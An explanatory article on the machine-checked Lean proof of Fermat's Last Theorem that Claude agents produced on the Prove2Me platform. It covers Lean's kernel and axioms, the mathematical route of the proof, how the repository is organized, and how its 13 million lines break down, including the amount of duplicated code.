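# The 13-Million-Line Lean Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem: Its Size, Structure and Usefulness

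## What was released and what is needed to judge it

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. On 4 September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, released a version of that proof that a computer can check from start to finish. It consists of about 13 million lines in the programming language Lean, and Claude wrote nearly all of them.

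Hardly anyone doubted the theorem. Kevin Buzzard leads the Imperial project, a human effort at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem in Lean, that is, to rewrite its proof in full detail for a computer. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he recalls already being 99.9% sure of the printed proof and says that mathematically we learn "essentially nothing" from the new work. The interest therefore lies in what the code contains and what people can do with it.

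### Lean and its kernel

A printed proof relies on readers to check it, and they can miss errors. Wiles first announced a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles took a year to close it, working partly with Richard Taylor.

A proof assistant is a program that takes over the checking. The author writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the program tests each inference against a fixed set of logical rules. Lean, which Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates to 2013, is both the language and the program. A very small piece of it looks like this:

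`theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof follows. Here the proof is just `rfl`, which means that both sides compute to the same value. Theorems in Anthropic's code have the same two parts, though their proofs can be far longer (one is 7,300 lines, according to Claude). Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts or rejects every proof, regardless of how it was written.

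The kernel still needs some starting assumptions, or axioms. Lean has three standard ones, and Lean's *Axioms and Computation* explains them roughly as follows:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a mathematician decides to treat related things as one (say, all numbers that leave the same remainder on division by 7), those things really do become equal in the new setting.
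- `Classical.choice`: from the bare fact that a collection is not empty, one may take an element of it.

None of the three concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, and Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean, also relies on all three.

Lean also lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof, and it then accepts the statement provisionally so that work can continue elsewhere. `sorry` relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove any statement. Lean's editor puts a blue double check mark beside a theorem once its proof is accepted, but according to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, the mark appears even if a lemma the theorem depends on still uses `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes such gaps by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems.

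Five days after Anthropic's release, the security company Trail of Bits showed why the axiom list matters. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsense proof of the theorem with the blue marks beside it. The trick uses a low-level function for slicing strings. Lean's logical definition of the function returned an empty string where the compiled code returned the whole string, so an author could prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from that contradiction. The proof relied on an option to trust compiled code, not on a kernel bug, and that option appears in the axiom list as a fourth entry. Anthropic's proof has only the standard three, which rules out both this trick and `sorry`.

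No tool can decide whether a formal statement means what people take it to mean. A reader can easily check this for the final theorem. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) prints the Lean statement, which takes a natural number n that is at least 3 and positive natural numbers a, b and c, and concludes `a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n`. Anyone who knows what a power is can confirm in a minute that this is Fermat's claim. The thousands of statements underneath it are harder to check.

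### Mathlib, and why formal proofs are long

Most people who formalize mathematics import what they need from Mathlib instead of starting from scratch. Mathlib passed two million lines on 28 October 2025, after about eight years (van Doorn 2025, *2 million*). It also has a group of people who have agreed to look after it. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 770 contributors and 60 reviewers, 28 of whom are maintainers who can accept new material.

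One of the two reasons formal proofs run long is that Lean needs every step, including those a human author leaves for a trained reader to fill in. This effect alone is moderate. The usual measure is the de Bruijn factor, the size of the formal proof divided by the size of the original, with both files compressed so that formatting doesn't distort the comparison. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) gives 4 as typical and 10 as not unusual. Counting named items gives a similar picture. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) counts 17 labelled statements in a paper proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture (a result about sets of numbers with few distinct sums) and at least 910 declarations, or named items, in the Lean version. Including the paper's numbered formulas and prose definitions lowers the ratio to roughly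 nine to one.

The second reason is that a human author can cite earlier work, but a formal proof has to include whatever the library lacks. This can add any amount of length, or none. The union-closed formalization, written in another proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, is slightly smaller than the original paper, even though 53 of its 240 lines prove things the paper left out. Its authors credit good automation and an existing formalization of the background theory.

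The published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long, made up of a 109-page paper by Wiles and a 20-page paper by Taylor and Wiles. The 13 million lines of Lean come to about 100,000 lines per printed page, far more than a de Bruijn factor of 4 or 10 would give. But this ratio is a poor guide to anything except the size of the download, because about 2.5 million of the lines are generated boilerplate and the 129 pages rely on a great deal of other work. One of the cited papers, by Barry Mazur, runs to 154 pages, another by Kenneth Ribet runs to 46, and Robert Langlands's contribution is a book. Buzzard speaks of thousands of pages of literature.

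### The release and the run

Anthropic published the code in a public GitHub repository, with a short README and a file called PROOF-PATH.md that describes how strong a version of each named result was proved. The repository also contains HTML pages, which Buzzard found easier to explore than the code in an editor. A post on Anthropic's website gives a general account. A 17-page companion PDF, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, contains a timeline, excerpts from Claude's reasoning, and Claude's assessment of its own code, made about two weeks after the run.

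Many of the figures on the code's quality come from that assessment, although it is odd to rely on an author to review its own work. The figures are more credible than this suggests because they are mostly counts (files, lines, repeated statements) that anyone with the repository can redo, and most of them are unflattering. Claude's remarks about the mathematics deserve more caution because Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematical claims in the excerpts.

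The run lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026. Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel on Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that DAPLab (2026) describes as a unified tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. The agents wrote statements, checked one another's statements, and proved them, using about six billion output tokens from an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. People wrote no mathematics during the run and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Their guidance consisted of remarks such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon", quoted in Anthropic's post.

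Besides Mathlib, the agents drew on the Imperial project and on flt-regular, an earlier Lean proof of special cases, and 106 files are adaptations of human-written code from those two. The eleven days probably don't include all of the work, since about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof come from earlier attempts without Prove2Me. Those attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state.

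### The route of the proof

The proof follows the argument of Wiles and Taylor–Wiles as Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor presented it in a 1995 survey. It is a proof by contradiction that relies on three kinds of object.

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation that sets y² equal to a cubic in x with no repeated root, and its points can be added to one another. A modular form is a function of a complex variable that has very many symmetries and can be written as an infinite series, whose coefficients often carry information about whole numbers. A Galois representation assigns a matrix to each symmetry of the algebraic numbers (the numbers that solve polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients).

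A solution for exponent n gives a solution for every divisor of n, so it is enough to rule out exponent 4, which Fermat did, and the odd primes. The main argument in Anthropic's code works for primes from 17 upward, according to Xena. flt-regular covers the smaller odd primes because it handles every odd prime with a technical property called regularity, and the first prime without that property is 37.

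Now suppose aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some larger prime p.

1. From the three numbers one writes down the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), the Frey curve. It would be a very strange curve. Its discriminant, the number that records at which primes the curve degenerates, is a perfect power with exponent 2p, apart from a factor that is a power of 2.
2. Adding a point to itself p times brings some points of the curve back to zero. There are p² such points, and the symmetries of the algebraic numbers shuffle them, which gives a Galois representation by 2×2 matrices modulo p. Mazur's work shows that this representation is irreducible, meaning that no line of these points maps to itself under every matrix. If one did, the Frey curve or a close relative would have a point of order p with rational coordinates, and Mazur's argument excludes that.
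3. The Frey curve is modular. In the Lean code this means that some modular form has coefficients matching the curve's point counts: for all but finitely many primes ℓ, the ℓ-th coefficient equals ℓ + 1 minus the number of points on the curve modulo ℓ. The argument starts at the prime 3, where the matrices form a group simple enough for a theorem of Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell to produce a modular form. If the representation modulo 3 fails to be irreducible enough, Wiles switches to the prime 5. Then comes the step that Wiles and Taylor–Wiles invented, modularity lifting, which passes from agreement modulo 3 or 5 to modularity of the curve itself. Its core is an equation between two rings, R = T: R describes all the Galois representations that could arise in a given setting, T those that come from modular forms, and equality leaves no room for one that doesn't.
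4. Every modular form has a level, a whole number that fixes which symmetries it must have. Ribet's theorem uses the irreducibility from step 2 and the odd discriminant from step 1 to replace the form with another whose level is only 2. But there are no nonzero forms of the required kind (cusp forms of weight 2) at level 2. So the Frey curve cannot exist, and neither can the solution.

The code proves the deep theorems in this chain only in the special cases the chain requires. Some of the definitions are also specialized. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define a modular curve by geometric properties, while the Lean definition requires only the matching coefficients. Asher did not find a Lean theorem that connects the two definitions.

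### Four different questions

Coverage of the release tended to present it as a single large achievement, summed up by one number. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) leads with the line count. SiliconANGLE reports the milestone together with Buzzard's remark that such machine-made formalizations are "now robust enough to be built upon", which is a separate question from whether the theorem holds. Anyone deciding what to do with the repository needs to ask four separate questions: whether the proof is correct, whether a person can read it, whether other projects can reuse it, and whether any of it should go into a shared library.

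A machine can nearly settle whether the proof is correct. The Lean manual recommends its strictest tool, comparator, for proofs that may be misleading, including unreviewed AI-written ones. Anthropic and Buzzard both ran it on this code, and the proof passed. The unusual definition of "modular" doesn't affect the correctness of the final theorem, because its statement never mentions modularity. A badly chosen definition could make an intermediate theorem worthless to a number theorist without making the conclusion about aⁿ + bⁿ any less certain.

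The kernel's acceptance of the proof doesn't show that people can read it. Anthropic stripped the comments before release because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. The kernel ignores comments, so removing them didn't affect the proof's validity, but it took away much of the explanation that would help a mathematician learn how Ribet's argument goes.

The remark about building on the code and Claude's own assessment can both be true, though they seem to conflict on reuse. Buzzard's stated reason is that the proof is "multi-layered", meaning that the agents built thousands of results on top of one another and the resulting proof worked. Claude's assessment quotes a warning, in the project's internal documentation at the time, that nobody should cite the code's versions of the classical theorems as the general theorems. A result about Frey curves alone is a good foundation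 for the next step of this proof, but it may be of no use to somebody who works on different curves.

A library's maintainers decide whether to merge code that they will then have to maintain, so it must be more than correct. Mathlib's maintainers want each theorem included once, in its general form, and they require contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them, so poor readability is also an obstacle to merging. Code can be reused without being merged, since another Lean project can import a separate repository directly. Anthropic says the version checked in August is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept". The project's internal README, which Claude quotes in its assessment, described the code as "not meant for upstreaming as it stands", where upstreaming means moving code into a shared library such as Mathlib.

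## How the code is organized

Much of the repository's awkwardness as library code comes from Prove2Me, the Columbia platform on which the agents wrote it. Prove2Me stores each theorem as a separate object with its own files, and the repository keeps that layout. It has tens of thousands of mostly short files, which are not grouped into folders by subject, such as elliptic curves or modular forms, and whose names give little indication of how they fit together.

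### What a card contains

A card, the platform's unit of work, consists of one theorem statement and, once the platform has accepted a proof, that proof. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains the system with a lemma from Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture. The lemma is about graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of them. It represents a graph as a symmetric matrix A whose entry in row u and column v is 1 or −1 if an edge joins u and v, and 0 if not. An eigenvalue of A is a number λ such that Ax = λx for some nonzero vector x. According to the lemma, at least one point has a number of neighbors greater than or equal to the largest eigenvalue of A.

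Let x be an eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue λ, and let v be the point where the entry of x is largest in absolute value. Row v of the equation Ax = λx makes λxᵥ a sum of terms ±xᵤ, one for each neighbor u of v. Each term has absolute value at most |xᵥ|, so λ|xᵥ| is at most |xᵥ| times the number of neighbors. Dividing by |xᵥ| shows that λ is at most the number of neighbors of v.

To put this lemma on the platform, an agent fills in a card:

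1. The description explains the mathematics in ordinary language. The platform's search works on these descriptions.
2. The preamble lists the files that the statement needs. Here all four come from Mathlib, but a preamble can also import definition files from Prove2Me itself.
3. The formal statement gives the lemma in Lean and has to end in `sorry`. The platform compiles it against a fixed version of Lean and Mathlib, and accepts the card if it compiles.

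The proof comes later, in a separate file and perhaps from a different agent. This file must contain a theorem named `solution`. With words in place of the longer expressions, the two files look like this:

```
-- statement file
theorem max_degree_ge_lambda_max (assumptions) :
    ∃ v, largest eigenvalue ≤ number of neighbors of v := by
  sorry

-- proof file
theorem solution (the same assumptions) :
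    ∃ v, largest eigenvalue ≤ number of neighbors of v := by
  (the actual proof)
```

The platform checks that `solution` has exactly the same type as the theorem on the card and uses no `sorry` or new axioms. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so matching types mean that the agent has proved exactly this statement. The platform would reject a proof that also assumed the graph has at least two points, because its type would be different. An agent can also disprove a statement by submitting a `solution` whose type is the negation.

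Compiling a statement shows only that it is well-formed Lean. The formal version of this lemma differs slightly from the printed one. It uses a bare relation between points instead of Mathlib's graph type, and it doesn't require the relation to be symmetric. These differences are harmless, and the bare relation makes the lemma easier to apply to parts of a hypercube, but other differences might be harmful. In Prove2Me's usual procedure, a human organizer confirms the goal, the definitions and the main lemmas one by one, with help from an agent that translates the Lean back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the source.

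In the Fermat run, some Claude agents wrote the statements and others reviewed them. Anthropic reports that the reviews caught several false statements early. But on the last day one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample before anyone had used the lemma in a proof. A false lemma can't corrupt the final theorem, because no agent will be able to prove it, but agents can do a lot of work that depends on it before the error is found.

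### Proof-sketches

A proof on Prove2Me may import theorems that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call any proof that imports other theorems from the platform a proof-sketch. Despite the name, a proof-sketch is a complete Lean proof with no `sorry` of its own, and it assumes only the imported statements.

Huang's theorem shows how this works. An n-dimensional hypercube has 2ⁿ corners, and an edge joins two corners if they differ in one coordinate. Choose more than half of the corners. The theorem is that some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbors. (The Lean statement avoids the square root and asks for n to be at most the square of the number of neighbors.) The proof-sketch imports a definition file for the hypercube and four theorems:

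- the maximum-degree lemma above;
- Cauchy's interlacing theorem, which limits how far the eigenvalues can move when one deletes some rows of a symmetric matrix and the matching columns;
- the eigenvalues of a particular matrix of Huang's, half of which are √n and half −√n;
- a small helper result connecting that matrix to the edges of the hypercube.

Suppose we choose 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners, one more than half, and keep only their rows and columns in Huang's matrix. By interlacing, the largest eigenvalue of this smaller matrix is at least the 2ⁿ⁻¹-th largest eigenvalue of the full matrix, which is √n. So by the maximum-degree lemma, some chosen corner has at least √n neighbors among them.

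An agent can write and submit all this before any of the four imported theorems has been proved. Each of the four is a separate card that any agent can work on without downloading or compiling Huang's theorem. Once all four are proved, the platform automatically marks the parent as proved. Nobody can edit a statement or proof-sketch after submitting it, so the parent can't break because a child was changed later.

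Under this rule, correcting a mistake in a statement requires a new card. On the Sensitivity project, one agent wrote a proof-sketch that relied on a theorem called `gotsman_linial`, and a second agent disproved the theorem. The first agent then posted `gotsman_linial_with_zero`, which added the missing boundary condition, and the corrected theorem closed the branch. Similarly, on day 9 of the Fermat run, the agents found a false statement in one branch, then corrected it and finished the branch in less than three hours. The agent that recorded this was by then on "ed.3" of one statement and "v6" of another.

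The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is built the same way on a much larger scale. An agent reduces a theorem to a few children, other agents reduce those, and the process continues until the remaining statements follow directly from Mathlib. One step in the Langlands–Tunnell part had been estimated to take weeks. A Claude agent had already reduced it to a more abstract theorem, and on day 10 the platform accepted a 7,300-line proof of that theorem, which completed the step. Another agent's card, which relied on the step, closed four minutes later. The whole process took two hours and sixteen minutes. Claude said this was mostly because a proof from a few days earlier already contained the hard part "in disguise".

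### Why statements and proofs have separate files

In an ordinary Lean project, each file imports the files it relies on, and changing a file makes Lean rebuild everything that depends on it. If a theorem's statement and proof share a file, even tidying up the proof forces a rebuild of every file that depends on it, although the statement hasn't changed. Prove2Me keeps the statement in a separate file that never changes, and theorems that rely on it import only that file, so a new proof requires only one compilation.

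The other reason is that agents' edits to the same files interfere with one another. This is partly why Chen and colleagues rejected the alternative of having many agents fill in the `sorry` placeholders in one shared set of files. Earlier agent swarms handled the problem by sending every change through a single merge queue, which became the bottleneck.

Lean's optional module system now addresses the first problem. It treats proofs as private to their file, so changing a proof doesn't affect other files (Ullrich, 2026, *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline*). A new project could get much of the saving while keeping each statement next to its proof, as human authors do. The mathematics therefore doesn't require the split in Anthropic's repository, which is a convenience for a large team of agents.

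Checking cards one at a time can also miss circular proofs, because if two cards had proof-sketches that each imported the other card, both sketches would compile. Such a loop should never reach the status "proved", since each card would need the other to be proved first, and Anthropic's later build of all the cards as a single Lean project would have failed on the circular import. No `sorry` remains in that project, so each statement must be connected to its real proof in some way. The saving may therefore not carry over to people who edit the released code. Unless the project uses the module system, changing a proof near the bottom probably forces Lean to rebuild files far above it.

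### The attempts that failed

In the earlier attempts without Prove2Me, the agents had some success before they lost track of the project's state. DAPLab adds that they duplicated one another's work.

More than 700,000 lines survive from those attempts, or 7% of the non-boilerplate lines. The largest finished project that Chen and colleagues list for Prove2Me, a textbook on bandit algorithms, has 151,000. Without the platform, then, the agents could write proofs in bulk but couldn't combine them into a proof of the whole theorem, so lack of skill at writing Lean was probably not the main trouble.

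Anthropic says the shared graph was especially useful against "memory degradation" and for parallel work. A language model has a limited working memory, so over several days an agent loses the details of what it and other agents did earlier. If the project's state were kept only in the agents' notes, it would degrade too. Prove2Me keeps the state in the graph, so an agent that has lost all its earlier context can look up which statements are still open, pick one, and find everything it needs to work on it in the statement's card. It can also search the descriptions before posting a new statement, in case another agent has already proved it.

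This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from people with a stake in the platform (Tianyi Peng, who started the Fermat effort at Anthropic, also leads the Columbia group), and it rests on a before-and-after comparison in which other things may have changed too. Chen and colleagues note that in their own earlier projects, better models and a better working environment arrived together, and that separating their effects would take an experiment with the same model in both settings. The platform solved coordination only between cards, and the proof files still contain a great deal of duplication.

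### Counting the files

Ullrich (2026), in a thread about the proof's performance, counts 60,475 Lean modules (a module is a single Lean file) on top of the 8,312 in Mathlib. Claude's own assessment has 60,474 files, and the odd one out may be a top-level file that only one of the counts includes. The total fits the card system well:

| Kind of file | Number | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
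| Statement files | 29,511 | one per card |
| Proof files | 29,511 | one per card |
| Definitions and everything else | about 1,450 | what is left over |
| Total | 60,475 | Ullrich's count |

The split in this table was calculated rather than counted from the files in each folder, but it agrees with what is known of the layout. Chen and colleagues describe a workspace with three folders, for definitions, theorems and solutions. In the Hacker News discussion that jlebar (2026) started, a user named fspeech reports that the repository's `Theorems/` folder is so large that GitHub doesn't display its Lean files beyond the letter A. Anyone who has downloaded the repository can test the table by running `find Theorems -name '*.lean' | wc -l`, which should print a number close to 29,511 if that folder contains only statements.

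The meaning of a statement depends on the definitions it uses. If the card system held throughout, these definitions come either from Mathlib or from the remaining 1,450 files. A number theorist who wants to know what the code means by "modular" or "semistable" therefore has at most about 1,450 files to check, roughly one for every twenty theorems, and can ignore the proofs. Some of these files may not contain definitions. For example, they may include the 106 files adapted from human-written projects.

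The median file has 63 lines, compared with 186 in Mathlib. Ullrich attributes the difference to Prove2Me, which gives each theorem of interest its own file and then moves the proof to a separate one. Nearly half of the files are therefore statement files, which contain no proof. These are probably mostly shorter than the proof files, in which case the median is close to the length of the longest statement files and the shortest proof files, and is a poor guide to the length of either kind. The mean is about 220 lines because some proof files are very long. Proof files contain an average of about 18 local lemmas, which are helper results that can't be used in other files.

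### From the final theorem down

At the top of the dependency graph is a card named `fermat_last_theorem`, which the agents put there on the first day. Directly below it is a single live child, `FLT.fermatLastTheorem`. Next comes the reduction to the Frey curve, for which the agents followed the Imperial project's plan. Anthropic's diagram of the milestones groups the rest under three core sub-theorems, which seem to be these:

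- Mazur's irreducibility result. The main input, which the agents called N1, is that a certain geometric object built from a modular curve has only finitely many rational points. The agents finished this branch on the evening of day 5.
- The modularity of the Frey curve. Under this are the Langlands–Tunnell theorem (done on the morning of day 11), the switch between the primes 3 and 5 (day 2), and the lifting step R = T. The agents proved one ingredient of the lifting step, the existence of the auxiliary primes that Taylor and Wiles used, on day 1, but the step itself stayed open until the end.
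- Ribet's theorem. The central argument was in place on day 8, though it still relied on other open statements.

The last open statement was proved at 10 pm on day 11. Within seconds the platform marked one card after another as proved, up through both R = T and Ribet's theorem to the top. Either that last statement supports both branches, or one branch relies on the other. The structure is therefore what Anthropic calls a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links without loops. DAPLab's word, "tree", is slightly misleading because one theorem can have many parents.

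### What the graph adds to the folders

A folder listing is alphabetical, but a reader can work out how an argument goes by following the links. The Mazur branch is an example. Mazur published two relevant papers, in 1977 and 1978, and Claude's impression is that people usually cite the later argument for the Frey curve. A human reviewer remarked that the code takes a different route. Claude then went back through the statements in the finished branch and agreed. They supply what the 1977 argument needs, and the branch does not use the key geometric step of the 1978 argument. A number theorist could check this account by following the same links, without reading any of the proofs in full.

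The graph also shows which of the proved theorems the final theorem depends on. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems on the platform, and the final theorem uses 29,511 of them. On day 7, the running total of finished theorems in the final theorem's part of the graph fell because the agents had changed the dependencies and no longer needed some of them.

Another use is to find out how much a simple-looking statement depends on. On day 4 an agent estimated that one lemma would take days to prove. When Claude looked at how the proof would have to go, it found that the lemma required Ribet's level lowering, which the project estimated would take months. Anyone who wants to extract a single result from the repository also needs to know how much that result depends on, and can't judge this from the length of its own file.

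Readers can find out what a theorem means by following the imports in its statement file to the definitions, and why it is true by following the imports in its proof file to the other theorems it relies on. For browsing the repository's web pages, fspeech recommends downloading everything and opening the top-level `index.html`, which doesn't require building the proof first.

The graph contains 29,511 theorems but none of the roughly 533,000 local lemmas inside the proof files, so if two agents proved the same helper result in different files, the graph doesn't link the copies.

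## What the 13 million lines consist of

Local lemmas outnumber the theorems in the dependency graph by eighteen to one. These lemmas and the generated preambles probably make up most of the repository, so "13 million lines" and "29,500 theorems" mean little unless the reader knows what each figure includes.

### The published totals

Sources give three line totals. Anthropic gives about 13 million for the version it checked in August, Claude's later assessment gives 13.5 million, and Buzzard reported "over 13.4 million" on Xena after compiling the code himself.

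| Figure | What it counts | As of |
|---|---|---|
| about 13 million lines | all the Lean code except Mathlib | version checked in August |
| 13.5 million lines | the 60,474 files | about the end of August |
| over 13.4 million lines | the repository as Buzzard compiled it | 4 September |
| about 10.5 million lines | the code without generated boilerplate | version checked in August |
| about 30,300 theorems | everything proved on the platform | end of the run, 17 August |
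| 29,511 theorems | those that the final theorem uses | recompiled on 18 August |
| about 533,000 local lemmas | helper results inside proof files | version checked in August |

The line totals are compatible. A repository of, say, 13.47 million lines has over 13.4 million, rounds to 13.5 million, and also rounds to 13 million. The versions may differ a little too, because by the time of Claude's assessment a move to a newer version of Lean had changed about a quarter of the proof files. Anyone with a copy of the repository can recount by running this in its top folder:

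`git ls-files -z '*.lean' | xargs -0 cat | wc -l`

The command counts only the repository's own files, so it leaves out the copy of Mathlib that a build downloads.

The two theorem totals differ by about 800 because the agents proved some statements that the finished proof doesn't need. That is under 3% of the total, but it doesn't include all of the agents' wasted effort, because the larger figure omits every unproved statement that an agent abandoned, replaced or found to be false. The "29,500" in Anthropic's announcement is the smaller figure rounded.

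### Generated preambles

Subtracting 10.5 million from the total leaves 2.5 or 3 million lines of boilerplate, depending on whether the total is 13 or 13.5 million, which is about a fifth of the lines. According to Claude's assessment, which Anthropic quotes, generated preambles take up 31% of the bytes. Both figures can be right if the boilerplate consists mainly of these preambles and a preamble line is on average 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as any other line.

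The preambles switch off instances and simp lemmas, which Lean otherwise applies automatically. An instance is a registered fact that Lean looks up when needed. For example, when an author writes x · y for two elements of a ring, Lean searches its instances to find which multiplication the dot means. A simp lemma is a rewriting rule, such as a + 0 = a, that the command `simp` uses whenever it simplifies an expression.

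Both can reach a file through its imports, and an unexpected one can break a correct proof. Suppose a proof calls `simp`, which reduces the goal to x + y = 3, and the next line applies a fact with exactly that form. If a newly imported file adds a simp lemma that turns the goal into x = 3 − y, the fact no longer matches the goal, and Lean rejects the proof even though the mathematics is correct.

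On Prove2Me this was a limited problem because each proof compiled against only the statements of its children. When Anthropic joined the cards into a single Lean project, a proof could presumably also pick up instances and simp lemmas from files far below it. The preambles switch these off so that, in Claude's words, "each proof's environment holds still". Lean's commands for this look as follows (the names are invented):

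```
attribute [-simp] some_rewriting_rule
attribute [-instance] some_registered_fact
```

Whether a proof compiles can depend on which parts of Mathlib its file has opened. On day 9 of the run, a file failed with "Ambiguous term" errors, which Claude traced to two opened parts of Mathlib that each contain something called `Gamma`. One is a group of matrices that appears in the theory of modular forms, and the other is the Gamma function of complex analysis. The fix was to write the full name or use a different notation.

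Library maintainers usually agree on one set of simp lemmas and repair whatever a new one breaks. Switching lemmas off file by file avoids that coordination but repeats similar text across files. If all 60,474 files have a preamble, the average preamble is 40 to 50 lines long. That would be most of a typical file, since Ullrich puts the median file length at 63 lines. If only the proof files have one, the average is 85 to 100 lines.

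Apart from this boilerplate, nearly everything in the repository is a definition or a proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard asked an agent to flag every line that was neither, and that it found about 100. The agent must have skipped imports and preambles, or the list would have run to millions. Buzzard inspected the 100 lines because they could have contained an exploit of a bug in Lean. The lines define a convenience tactic, a command that constructs part of a proof.

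### What the local lemmas are for

Much of a formal proof is bookkeeping that ordinary written proofs leave out. In the maximum-degree lemma from the Sensitivity project, for example, the rows of a matrix are labeled by the points of a graph. Mathlib labels the matrix's eigenvalues both by their rank in size and by these row labels. The formal proof that Chen and colleagues print begins by converting one labeling into the other, before the argument about neighbors.

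An agent that needs such a conversion more than once can state it as a local lemma at the top of the proof file and reuse it. Some of the 533,000 local lemmas surely contain real mathematics, since each agent decides whether to post an intermediate result as a card or keep it in the file.

### Code from other projects and earlier attempts

The 106 files adapted from the Imperial project and flt-regular make up fewer than one in 500 of the repository's files. Even if each were 1,500 lines long, Mathlib's limit for a file, they would contain little more than 1% of the repository's lines.

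The borrowed human-written files are more important than their length suggests. The agents took the small prime exponents from flt-regular, but they also reused harder material. According to Claude's assessment in Anthropic's companion document, files from the Imperial project went into the code for deformation rings and Taylor–Wiles patching, which are part of the machinery behind R = T. So almost all of the text is machine-written, but the agents had human models for some of the hardest parts.

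The failed attempts before Prove2Me account for 7% of the non-boilerplate code, or roughly 735,000 lines. That is probably more than four times as many lines as the adapted files contain.

### Duplication

Claude's assessment gives three figures for repeated code:

- About 40% of the theorem statements in proof files are exact repeats of one that another proof file already contains.
- About a fifth of all lines in proof files are verbatim copies of declarations found elsewhere.
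- One basic lemma appears again in more than 300 files.

The first figure implies that about 213,000 of the 533,000 local lemmas are repeats, which leaves about 320,000 different statements. The true number of different lemmas is probably lower, because a word-for-word comparison misses repeats when two agents stated the same lemma with different variable names or with the assumptions in a different order.

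The second figure comes to at most 2.7 million lines, and probably more than two million, since the proof files hold most of the code. It is lower than the first partly because repeated lemmas are likely to be short, and partly because two agents can state a lemma identically but prove it differently, which counts as a repeated statement but not as a copied proof. The many exact copies suggest that agents often pasted code from one file into another, although agents running the same model may also have written some short proofs identically by chance.

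The cause is the way Prove2Me isolates each card. Suppose two cards, A and B, both need the conversion between eigenvalue labels. The two proof files might look like this:

```
-- proof file of card A
theorem eigenvalue_labels (assumptions) : (the conversion) := (proof)
theorem solution (assumptions of A) : (statement of A) := (proof)

-- proof file of card B
theorem eigenvalue_labels (assumptions) : (the conversion) := (proof)
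theorem solution (assumptions of B) : (statement of B) := (proof)
```

The agent working on B can't import A's proof file, because proofs on the platform import only statement and definition files. The import would also fail because both proof files declare a theorem called `solution`, and Lean doesn't allow a file to declare a name that one of its imports already declares.

The agent could post the conversion as a separate card for both A and B to import, but that takes several steps, and writing a five-line lemma again is much quicker. The agent may also miss an existing version, because the platform's search covers card descriptions but not the contents of proof files.

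Nobody has a reason to clean up afterwards either. An accepted proof-sketch can't change, and a tidier replacement would not bring the final theorem any closer. Prove2Me's automatic checks don't detect when an agent proves something already proved, as a reviewer in a human-run library might, so a proof file can contain any number of copied lemmas. Each agent repeated the basic lemma in a few lines, and only someone who looks at all 300 files together would see the waste.

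Chen and colleagues recognized the risk of duplication but addressed it at the level of cards. They describe how several agents can formalize the same lemma in incompatible ways, so that none can build on another's version. To prevent this, they designate important lemmas as milestones, each with a single approved Lean statement that all agents use. Milestones prevent rival versions of a major theorem, but they don't stop agents from duplicating small helper results.

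Most of the copied lines must come from the successful run. Agents in the failed attempts also duplicated one another's work, but only about 735,000 lines from those attempts survive.

On the night the proof was finished, Claude estimated that joining all the cards into one Lean environment would take about a week of "de-duplication work". Two days later, Anthropic had the whole tree building as a single project. The duplicated text was still there when Claude made its assessment at the end of the month, so joining the cards probably involved resolving name clashes more than removing repeated text.

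### Lines and tokens per theorem

Dividing the totals gives the following averages:

| Average | All lines (13 million) | Without boilerplate (10.5 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines per card | 440 | 355 |
| Lines per theorem or local lemma | 23 | 19 |
| Output tokens per line | 460 | 570 |

The second row divides by 562,500, the sum of the 29,511 theorems and the 533,000 local lemmas. This total excludes definitions, so the real averages are slightly lower.

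Cards average 440 lines, but their lengths vary widely. The 7,300-line proof from day 10 is more than sixteen times the average. According to Claude's assessment, over 900 files have more than 1,500 lines each, so 1.5% of the files contain at least a tenth of the code. The average of 19 lines per theorem or local lemma is more informative, because most individual results are fairly short and the repository is large because it contains more than half a million of them.

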